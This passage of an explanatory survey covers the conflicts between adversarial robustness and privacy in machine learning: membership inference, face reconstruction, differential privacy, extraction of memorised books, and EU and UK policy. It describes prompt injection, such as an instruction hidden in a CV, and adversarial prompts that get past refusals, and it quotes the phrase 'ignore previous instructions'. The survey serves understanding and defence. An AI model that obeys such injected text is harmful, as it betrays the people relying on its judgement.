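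$$\phi=\log\frac{c}{1-c},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{p(\phi\mid\text{record in training data})}{p(\phi\mid\text{record not in training data})}$$

Suppose the shadow models' scores for a difficult picture follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 5 for models trained on the picture and 2 for models that weren't. If the target model is 99% confident, $\phi$ is 4.6, and membership makes this score about 27 times as likely. For an easy picture, the centres might be 6.5 and 6. Membership then makes the score for 99.9% confidence only 1.4 times as likely, so the higher confidence is much weaker evidence of membership.

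At low false-positive rates, LiRA identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks did. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) states that LiRA is still widely regarded as the best of the attacks that use only a model's outputs when the false-positive rate is extremely low.

### Why adversarial training can reveal members

The main evidence that robustness conflicts with privacy comes from *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019). They used two versions of the low-loss attack on models made robust with other researchers' methods. One version used the model's confidence on the unaltered input, and the other used its confidence after PGD had perturbed that input. The table gives the result of the more successful version for each model, with PGD-based adversarial training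 as the defence. The last dataset contains smartphone movement readings instead of images.

| Data | Membership accuracy, ordinary model | Membership accuracy, adversarially trained model | Its robust accuracy on training data | Its robust accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.9% | 68.8% | 99.0% | 77.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.1% | 64.5% | 96.9% | 68.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | 96.1% | 46.6% |
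| Phone sensors | 55.4% | 60.1% | 92.5% | 73.8% |

The leakage is largely explained by the sharp drop in robust accuracy from training to test data, shown in the last two columns. Schmidt and colleagues had found the same drop on CIFAR-10. Because of it, an attacker can perturb a picture and guess "member" if the model still classifies it correctly. On CIFAR-10 this rule would catch 96.1% of members and wrongly flag 46.6% of non-members, for an average accuracy of 74.7%, close to the 75.7% that Song and colleagues achieved using the model's confidence. The rule also comes within a point of their results on Fashion-MNIST and the phone data. On Yale Face it gives only 60.7%, so the confidence scores there must reveal more about membership than this rule captures.

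Song and colleagues tested the explanation by varying the training. Membership accuracy was 67.2% when they used attacked versions of half the CIFAR-10 training pictures and 72.2% when they used attacked versions of three quarters. It also rose with the perturbation budget, from 66.5% at 2/255 to 75.7% at 8/255. In another test, they removed a few training pictures, retrained the networks and measured how much the confidence on those pictures changed. The robust network depended more on individual pictures than the ordinary one did.

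Some robust models leaked less than ordinary ones. On Fashion-MNIST, membership inference attacks were 51 to 53% accurate against models trained with three provable defences, compared with 57.1% against the ordinary network. But the robust models fit even their training data poorly, and their clean test accuracy was between 74% and 86%, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. When Song and colleagues used one of these defences on a smaller set of CIFAR-10 pictures that the network could fit, the robust model again leaked more than the ordinary one.

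A more encouraging exception came from adversarial training with an added penalty for differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty raised robust test accuracy from 68.1% to 78.7% and cut membership inference accuracy from 64.5% to 51.5%, below that of the ordinary network, but clean accuracy fell to 87.0%. So a model can be more robust and also leak less, at least by this measure. On Yale Face, the penalty also helped, but the network still leaked more than the ordinary one.

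Song and colleagues also softened the confidence scores by dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This made their attacks less accurate. But it doesn't change which label scores highest, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who only checks whether the model still classifies a perturbed picture correctly.

All these results are averages, a measure that Carlini and colleagues later criticised. They show that the gap between behaviour on training and test data is larger for robust models, but not that an attacker could confidently identify particular training examples. Averages also hide large differences between classes. A stronger attack on the robust CIFAR-10 network inferred membership with 69% accuracy for cars and 91% for cats.

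Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved that adversarial training can either raise or lower the leakage. He studied a linear classifier with bounded weights and two classes of data. Each input value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, centred on $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. He measured leakage by the gap between average loss on test and training data. With $n$ training examples and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, adversarial training gives a larger gap than ordinary training when

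$$\cosh\!\left(\frac{n\mu\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}\right) > \exp\!\left(\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 25 examples, the left side is 1.01 and the right side is 1.03, so the robust classifier leaks slightly less. With 400 examples, the values are 3.8 and 1.6, so it leaks more. Raising the budget to $\varepsilon = 3$ makes it leak less again, but an attacker with that budget can erase a signal of size 1, which leaves no robust signal to learn.

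Hayes reports that leakage on real image sets such as CIFAR-10 also depends on the budget and the amount of data. But in his main comparison there, the robust networks always leaked more than the ordinary one. *DeMem* (2024) likewise treats extra leakage as the normal result of adversarial training. It proposes a method that reduces the leakage and, the paper says, preserves robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

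### Recognisable faces from robust models

Model inversion also connects robustness and privacy. The attacker starts with a blank image and changes its pixels to raise the model's score for a chosen class, much as PGD does. With an ordinary network, the result is usually an adversarial example that looks meaningless to a person. Small, meaningless changes don't work on a robust network, so the attack has to produce an image that resembles the class.

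*Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) found that an attacker could extract much more recognisable images from an adversarially trained network than from an ordinary one on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network classified the attacker's image as a bird after three steps, while the adversarially trained one needed 1,136. The study compared only three networks and judged the images partly by eye. A recognisable bird also reveals nothing private and isn't necessarily a copy of any training picture. The danger is greater in face recognition, where each class is one person.

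Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, studied networks that recognise faces. Their attacker tried to reconstruct faces from the training data, using the network's weights and an image generator that could produce realistic faces. They counted a reconstruction as successful if a separate classifier identified it as the right person. Across three published defences, they could accurately predict the attack's success rate from how vulnerable each network was to adversarial examples ($R^2 = 0.95$). The defences seemed to protect privacy by making the networks rely more on non-robust features, which don't look like a face.

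To test this, they reversed adversarial training by rewarding a network for relying on non-robust features. The share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation. However, a network trained this way is easier to fool.

They also found that memorisation alone doesn't enable inversion. A network trained on faces with shuffled names learned 99.6% of the false names, but the attack couldn't reconstruct recognisable people from it. That network would still be an easy target for membership inference. It got only 0.1% of test faces right, so an attacker who knew the label attached to each face could identify members almost perfectly by checking whether the network gave that label. A defence against one kind of leakage therefore may not prevent another.

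In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) extended the same group's work to thirteen kinds of training. Privacy defences had the same problem as many defences against adversarial examples, in that they had looked strong only because the standard attack got stuck. Changing the attack's loss and taking larger steps raised its success rate from 10.5% to 69.2% against one defence and from 40.1% to 87.3% against another.

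Smith and colleagues also showed that the comparison between ordinary and robust networks depends on who judges the reconstructions. They gave the same images to an ordinary classifier and to an adversarially trained one, and measured how often each recognised the right person:

| Network under attack | FaceScrub, ordinary judge | FaceScrub, robust judge | CelebA, ordinary judge | CelebA, robust judge |
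|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial training, smaller budget | 67.6% | 93.4% | 41.5% | 71.3% |
| Adversarial training, larger budget | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% |

Robust networks appear to leak less than the ordinary one when an ordinary network is used to evaluate the reconstructed faces, but far more when a robust network is used. There is reason to trust the robust evaluator, because robust networks respond to image changes more like people do. But it may also be biased towards reconstructions from other robust networks because it uses similar features. Asking people whether they recognise the faces would be a better test.

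With the stronger attacks and the robust judge, robustness predicted leakage fairly well even for defences that Smith and colleagues hadn't used to fit the prediction (a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.74, up from 0.60 with the standard attack and judge). But the network trained with the larger budget didn't consistently leak more than the one trained with the smaller budget. The relationship needs to be confirmed by other groups and on data other than faces.

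### Limiting what one record can change

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Let $A$ be a randomised algorithm, such as a training method, and let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in one person's record. The algorithm is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P\big(A(D)\in S\big)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon_p}\,P\big(A(D')\in S\big)+\delta_p$$

Most papers call the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget, so it is written $\varepsilon_p$ here. The smaller $\varepsilon_p$ is, the less one record can change the probabilities. The other parameter, $\delta_p$, which is not a perturbation, allows a small exception to this limit.

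The guarantee directly limits membership inference. If $S$ is the set of trained models for which an attacker would say "member", then the true-positive rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon_p}$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta_p$. With $\varepsilon_p = 0.5$ and $\delta_p = 0$, any attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can identify at most 0.16% of members. With $\varepsilon_p = 8$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon_p}$ is nearly 3,000, so the formula places no limit on the true-positive rate at that false-positive rate.

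The standard way to train a network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It computes a separate gradient for each training example, shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, and adds random noise to their sum before updating the weights. The limit stops any one example from having a large effect on the update, and the noise hides the remaining effect.

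### The same guarantee applied to pixels

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, noticed that the definition of differential privacy also fits an attack on a picture, if the picture is treated as the database and its pixels as the records. If a small change to the pixels can only slightly alter the probabilities of a network's outputs, it can't change a clear decision. Their method, PixelDP, adds a layer of noise to the network, runs it many times on each picture and averages the scores. Randomised smoothing also uses repeated noisy runs, but counts each run's output as a vote instead of averaging scores.

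The noise is calibrated to a chosen attack size and norm. Within that size, an attacker can divide the average score of the top label by at most $e^{\varepsilon_p}$ and multiply a rival's by at most the same factor, if $\delta_p$ is zero. The top label therefore stays on top whenever

$$\text{top score} > e^{2\varepsilon_p}\times\text{highest rival score}$$

Suppose that $\varepsilon_p = 0.5$, the top score is at least 0.75 and no rival scores more than 0.25. The attacker cannot push the top score below 0.75/1.65 = 0.45 or raise a rival above 0.25 × 1.65 = 0.41, so the top class stays ahead. The formula gives the same answer in one step, because 0.75 exceeds 0.25 × $e$ ≈ 0.68. As with randomised smoothing, the certificate holds only with high probability because it relies on sampling.

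PixelDP protects a prediction from changes to the pixels, but it doesn't protect the people in the training data. Song and colleagues' membership attack was right 64.4% of the time on a PixelDP network for CIFAR-10, compared with 55.9% on an ordinary network. The same mathematics can give robustness or privacy, depending on whether the "records" are pixels or people, but a guarantee of one doesn't imply a guarantee of the other.

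### Robustness after private training

Experiments disagree about whether training with DP-SGD makes a network easier to fool. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) used five measures of robustness, including accuracy under PGD attacks and accuracy on corrupted images, and found that private training could lower or raise robustness. It found no conflict between privacy and robustness when the noise was large. But *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) found that more noise tended to make networks less robust, especially when the limit on each gradient's size was high.

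*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Robustness depended heavily on the gradient limit and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). A developer can change both without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as the noise grows in proportion to the limit. With suitable settings, private networks were at least as robust as ordinary ones. The settings that gave the highest clean accuracy differed from those that gave the highest robustness, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may well get a fragile network.

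Newer theory still suggests that privacy and robustness conflict. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) finds that the privacy noise adds a term to the loss under attack, which suggests that the noise makes these small networks more vulnerable. Other effects of the training settings could outweigh this term in a particular network, so the result doesn't contradict the 2022 experiments.

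*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains that combining DP-SGD with adversarial training to get both privacy and robustness is difficult because developers must account for how much privacy each attacked version of a picture uses up. *DeMem* adds that differential privacy does the most harm to examples with a low privacy risk, and that robustness depends on those examples. Developers can't assume that a private network is as robust as the ordinary one it replaces, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that private training makes networks fragile.

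### Text that language models repeat

Language models can leak private text directly because they sometimes repeat their training data exactly. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early researchers recovered hundreds of verbatim passages, including rare and sensitive ones. Later work found that larger models repeat more of their training data, and that text that appears more often in the data is easier to recover.

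The amounts of text extracted are now much larger. For some copyrighted books, researchers have extracted nearly the full text from models with public weights. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* also describes evidence that commercial systems can produce substantial portions of such books almost word for word, despite safeguards against this.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models on fourteen books. In most cases, inspection of the output found near-verbatim text from at least part of the first chapter, after which the output often departed from the book. The paper treats its results as a loose lower bound on what the models have memorised of these books. Tests on fourteen books can't establish how much a model has memorised overall, and the paper warns against using the results to rank the four models. The experiments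 are also hard to repeat because companies change their systems.

A long exact match is very strong evidence of memorisation, unless the attacker supplied much of the text in the prompt. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* cites research arguing that hints in prompts have inflated some estimates of memorisation. Results for famous books are a poor guide to the risk for private records, because a novel may appear many times in the training data and a patient's letter only once. The model may be much less likely to reproduce the letter, but doing so could cause more harm.

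Robustness can support privacy when a commercial model has memorised a text but refuses to repeat it. Attackers use adversarial prompts to get past the refusal, and a more robust refusal would reduce this leakage, although the text would remain in the weights. A more robust refusal would not help if the weights are public, because users can then run the model without the company's safeguards.

### Perturbations as protection from models

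Some people use adversarial perturbations to keep models from learning about them. Fawkes, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020, slightly alters photographs of a person's face before the person posts them online. A face-recognition model trained on the altered photographs should learn the wrong features for that person and then fail to recognise them in an unaltered photograph.

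The same group later made two tools for artists. Glaze changes an artwork so that an image generator trained on it learns a different style from the one people see. Nightshade is designed to damage image generators by altering pictures of one thing so that a generator trained on them learns to draw another. Both tools poison the training data and depend on the perturbation working on models that the artist has never seen.

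The protection is weak because the person who posts a picture has to act first. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued that a company can train its network on examples of the altered photographs, or keep them until better networks are available. The user can't strengthen a photograph that the company has already copied. An adaptive attacker has the same advantage over a published defence, but here the company training the model is the one that adapts.

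Hönig and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about art in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They found that ordinary image processing, such as enlarging a picture with standard software, let a generator imitate protected artworks. LightShed, a tool presented in 2025, detects and removes the perturbations that tools such as Nightshade add.

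Such tools may still hinder a company that collects pictures in bulk without cleaning them. Their failures also don't mean that perturbations have stopped fooling networks, because an artist's perturbation has to work against every model anyone trains on the picture for as long as copies exist, while an attacker's only has to fool the spam filter in use that day once.

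## Law, fairness and public policy

Companies usually fix a security flaw by correcting the faulty code and sending out an update. This works well against SQL injection, an old attack on websites. When a website puts a visitor's name into a database command, an attacker can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database may run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs that text.

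Programmers cannot fix an adversarial vulnerability by correcting a faulty line of code. They can retrain the model on the reported input, but an attacker may find a similar input that also causes an error. If the model failed because it relies on a fragile pattern in its data, retraining on similar data will probably teach it the pattern again, and a competitor's model may share the weakness. If the failure was a quirk of one trained model, retraining may remove it, but the new model will probably have quirks of its own. Companies and regulators therefore have to decide how much vulnerability to accept and who pays when it causes harm.

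### What official guidance accepts

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three kinds of defence against adversarial examples that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which checks a network's behaviour mathematically. All three trade some accuracy for robustness and take extra computation. According to the report, formal methods are so expensive in avionics and cryptography that companies mainly use them where regulations require it.

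Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. The result doesn't show how hard that prompt would be to find, and they still recommend testing before release because it can make attacks too difficult for many attackers. But they think organisations that trust models with high-stakes decisions may need protections beyond testing. Their guidance is voluntary and deliberately doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk.

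The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar position on prompt injection in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by NCSC technical director David C, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score job applications. An applicant hides an instruction in his CV to approve him. The parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection have no equivalent here, because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

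This argument is based on how language models work, not on an experiment, and training might still make the attack rare. But filters for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" are a weak defence, since an attacker can reword them in endless ways. David C advises developers to limit what the system can do, using ordinary software outside the model. He likes a rule from an online discussion that a model that reads a stranger's text keeps only the privileges the stranger would have. He also suggests logging failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually need several tries. He thinks a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

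In January 2026, the European standards organisation ETSI turned this kind of advice into a baseline standard, EN 304 223 (ETSI, 2026). The standard has 13 principles covering a system's life from design to retirement, and its list of threats includes adversarial attacks and data poisoning.

### The duty in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to protect them against adversarial examples. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 15* (the European Commission's online copy, as of April 2026), these systems must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err.

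At best, developers can prevent only some attacks on learned systems, and most published detectors have failed against attackers who knew about them. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. Resolving an attack may require a repair that doesn't exist. Responding to an attack and controlling its effects are more realistic, because a company can do both without fixing the model, for example by having a person check any large payment.

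The article requires protection appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and a mismatch between their terms and those of machine-learning research. Researchers use "robustness" for performance under both deliberate attacks and natural changes in the data, whereas the Act deals with errors and faults in paragraph 4 and with attacks in paragraph 5. The X-ray classifier discussed earlier, which relies on the texture left by one hospital's scanner, could fail in either way. A failure after the hospital buys a new scanner seems to belong under paragraph 4, while one caused by someone altering the texture on purpose belongs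 under paragraph 5. A provider that assigns the paragraphs to separate teams could easily miss that the two failures have the same cause.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in biometrics, employment and education, will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake this delay for a general pause in regulation.

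### The unfinished standard

Technical standards are meant to supply the details that the EU's AI Act leaves open. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved the first such standard, on quality management, in the summer of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert reports that it took effect on 14 October. The standard helps a company organise its work but does not guarantee that its models are robust.

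The standard for Article 15(5), prEN 18282, is still a draft. The May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), accepts that nobody can eliminate all the risks. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to adversarial attacks, and on testing, including what the tester should assume the attacker knows. The testing clause could matter a great deal, because many defences that researchers later broke had passed tests against attackers who didn't know how those defences worked.

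The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation", but the Act has no such size limit. Real attackers often make large changes, such as cropping a picture or wearing a wig, so a company that tested only small perturbations could miss the attacks it is most likely to face. The draft's scope repeats the Act's broader wording, and its testing clause requires the provider to identify the relevant attacks, so a provider that read the draft carefully would test for more than small perturbations. The final version would be safer if the definition matched the scope.

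Public comment on the draft standard prEN 18282 closed in Germany on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast-track procedure for AI standards. If the public enquiry is positive, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, companies will get a standard sooner, but it may contain weaknesses that commenters have already pointed out.

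### Unequal protection

A test of "appropriate" robustness could easily rely on an average, which can hide large differences between classes. A network with 73.7% robust accuracy on ten equally common classes might score about 78% on nine of them and only 34% on the tenth. Vassilev and colleagues warn that optimising a system for robustness can make it less fair and less accurate. Privacy can also be unequal, since membership inference works better on some classes than others.

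A made-up example shows how a defence can create such a gap. Suppose a classifier receives one number per case and labels the case "B" if the number is above a cut-off. The numbers in class A follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those in class B follow one centred on 6 with a standard deviation of 2. The classes are equally common, and an attacker can move any number by 1.5.

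| What the developer optimises | Cut-off | Clean accuracy, A | Clean accuracy, B | Robust accuracy, A | Robust accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average clean accuracy | 2.22 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 76.6% | 87.2% |
| Average robust accuracy | 2.92 | 99.8% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 78.5% |
| The lower of the two robust accuracies | 2.50 | 99.4% | 96.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Optimising for average robustness raises average accuracy under attack from 81.9% to 85.4%, but it makes class B easier to attack. B's cases are more spread out, so few lie near the cut-off, and moving the cut-off towards B protects more cases in A than it exposes in B. Protecting the two classes equally lowers the average by only 1.2 percentage points.

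The last row suggests a change to adversarial training. Instead of minimising the average loss under attack, a developer could minimise the loss for whichever class or group does worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_g}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $g$ is a class or group, and $D_g$ is the distribution of its data. This remedy is harder to apply to real networks because they are often much less robust on new pictures than on their training pictures. The training loss may therefore not show which group is worst protected, so the developer needs separate test data for each group. With only 50 test cases, a measured robust accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. For groups of people, the developer must also know who belongs to which group, and collecting that information creates a privacy risk.

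A difference in robustness between groups of people can be unfair in a way that a difference between cars and cats is not. If a bank's face recognition is easier to fool with imitations of one ethnic group's faces, people in that group are more exposed to fraud, even if the system scores very well on average. To find such gaps, a regulator has to ask for results by group, under the same attack and budget. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy, robustness and other qualities together, because a defence that improves one may harm another.

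### Reporting a flaw that has no patch

One policy question is whether the existing system for reporting software vulnerabilities can handle adversarial flaws in deep learning models. In that system, a researcher generally tells the company privately, the company prepares a fix, and a public catalogue records the flaw and the affected versions.

The case for keeping this system is that many attacks on models are also flaws in a particular product. EchoLeak has an ordinary catalogue entry because it affected a product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers who attacked Gmail's file classifier worked with Google, which then deployed a defence. Companies already have staff who receive such reports. A separate system for AI could leave researchers unsure where to report a flaw that involves both a model and ordinary code.

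Critics can reply that the system depends on flaws being distinct and fixable. Every undefended image classifier has an enormous number of adversarial examples, so listing each one would be pointless, and a single entry for all neural networks would be too general to act on. A company can block the reported input and declare the flaw fixed, even though a slightly different input still works. An attack that transfers between models may affect dozens of companies, and publishing it after a fixed deadline helps attackers if no company has a remedy.

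The existing system seems to suit flaws in how a product uses a model, such as an assistant that lets a stranger's e-mail trigger a file transfer. It suits weaknesses in the model itself less well, but catalogues could adapt by recording an attack method, a threat model and a success rate instead of a single bad input. An entry for the Gmail classifier would give the attack's success rate before and after Google added its defence. Catalogues could then accurately list a flaw as "reduced", as well as "open" or "fixed".

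### Who pays for the harm

Liability raises a similar dispute. Defenders of ordinary fault rules can point out that these rules have always required companies to take reasonable care, not to make perfect products. Courts can apply that test to a model as they do to a drug with known side effects. The draft EU standard would help them apply it, since providers must record the threats they considered and justify any alternative measures.

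The main objection to relying on negligence law is that victims may be unable to prove their case. An adversarial input may leave no sign that anyone altered it, and even a known attack doesn't show that a more careful developer would have prevented it. Responsibility may also be split between the company that trained the model, the one that built it into a product and the one that used it. If most of an industry has weak defences, a company can argue that it did no worse than its competitors. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, would avoid much of this difficulty. It would also discourage companies from using models where the remaining risk is too high. But companies and insurers can't easily estimate a cost that depends on unknown attackers, so they might abandon useful systems along with dangerous ones.

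Since adversarial vulnerability is now well known, courts could often examine how a company designed the system around a model rather than the model's weights. Suppose a prompt injection makes an office assistant send out a client's files. The victim may never be able to show that better training would have stopped it, but could show that the company let the assistant read strangers' messages and send files without asking anyone, an ordinary design decision that official guidance had warned against. This approach works less well for a diagnostic classifier, which only gives an answer, so the case for strict liability is stronger there.

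### When robustness serves surveillance

Most research on adversarial examples treats the attacker as the wrongdoer, but the term "attacker" also covers a protester who wears patterned make-up to stop a police camera from recognising her. A more robust camera system makes it harder for her to stay anonymous. Artists who alter their pictures to keep image generators from copying their style are also attackers in this sense, and Vassilev and colleagues note that people with bad intentions could use the artists' tools to poison training data on a large scale.

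The AI Act doesn't resolve this conflict. Its high-risk rules cover biometrics and law enforcement, so the duty to resist attacks can apply to systems used to watch people. Paragraph 5 refers to "unauthorised" third parties, while the draft standard, which adapts another passage of the Act, refers to "malicious" ones. The protester is probably unauthorised, but it is hard to call her malicious. Engineers can't build that distinction into the system anyway, because a defence against make-up works the same whoever is wearing it.

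But fragile face recognition also harms the public. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts by fraudsters to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people to claim unemployment benefits. A system that is easy to fool can also mistake an innocent person for a suspect. And fragility protects privacy poorly, because it mainly helps people who know how to exploit it, and only until the operator retrains the model. Privacy tools that alter photographs have already shown this weakness.

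In a country whose courts and legislature can restrain the police, legal limits on surveillance are a convincing alternative to evading it with adversarial examples. The law can limit where cameras operate and how long anyone keeps the data, which also protects people who have never heard of adversarial examples. Under a government that ignores such limits, evasion may be the only protection people have, even if it often fails. Researchers who publish a better defence against adversarial examples can't choose which government uses it. The concern that robustness helps surveillance is therefore a weak argument for leaving systems fragile, but a good argument for deciding whether a surveillance system should exist before requiring it to be robust.
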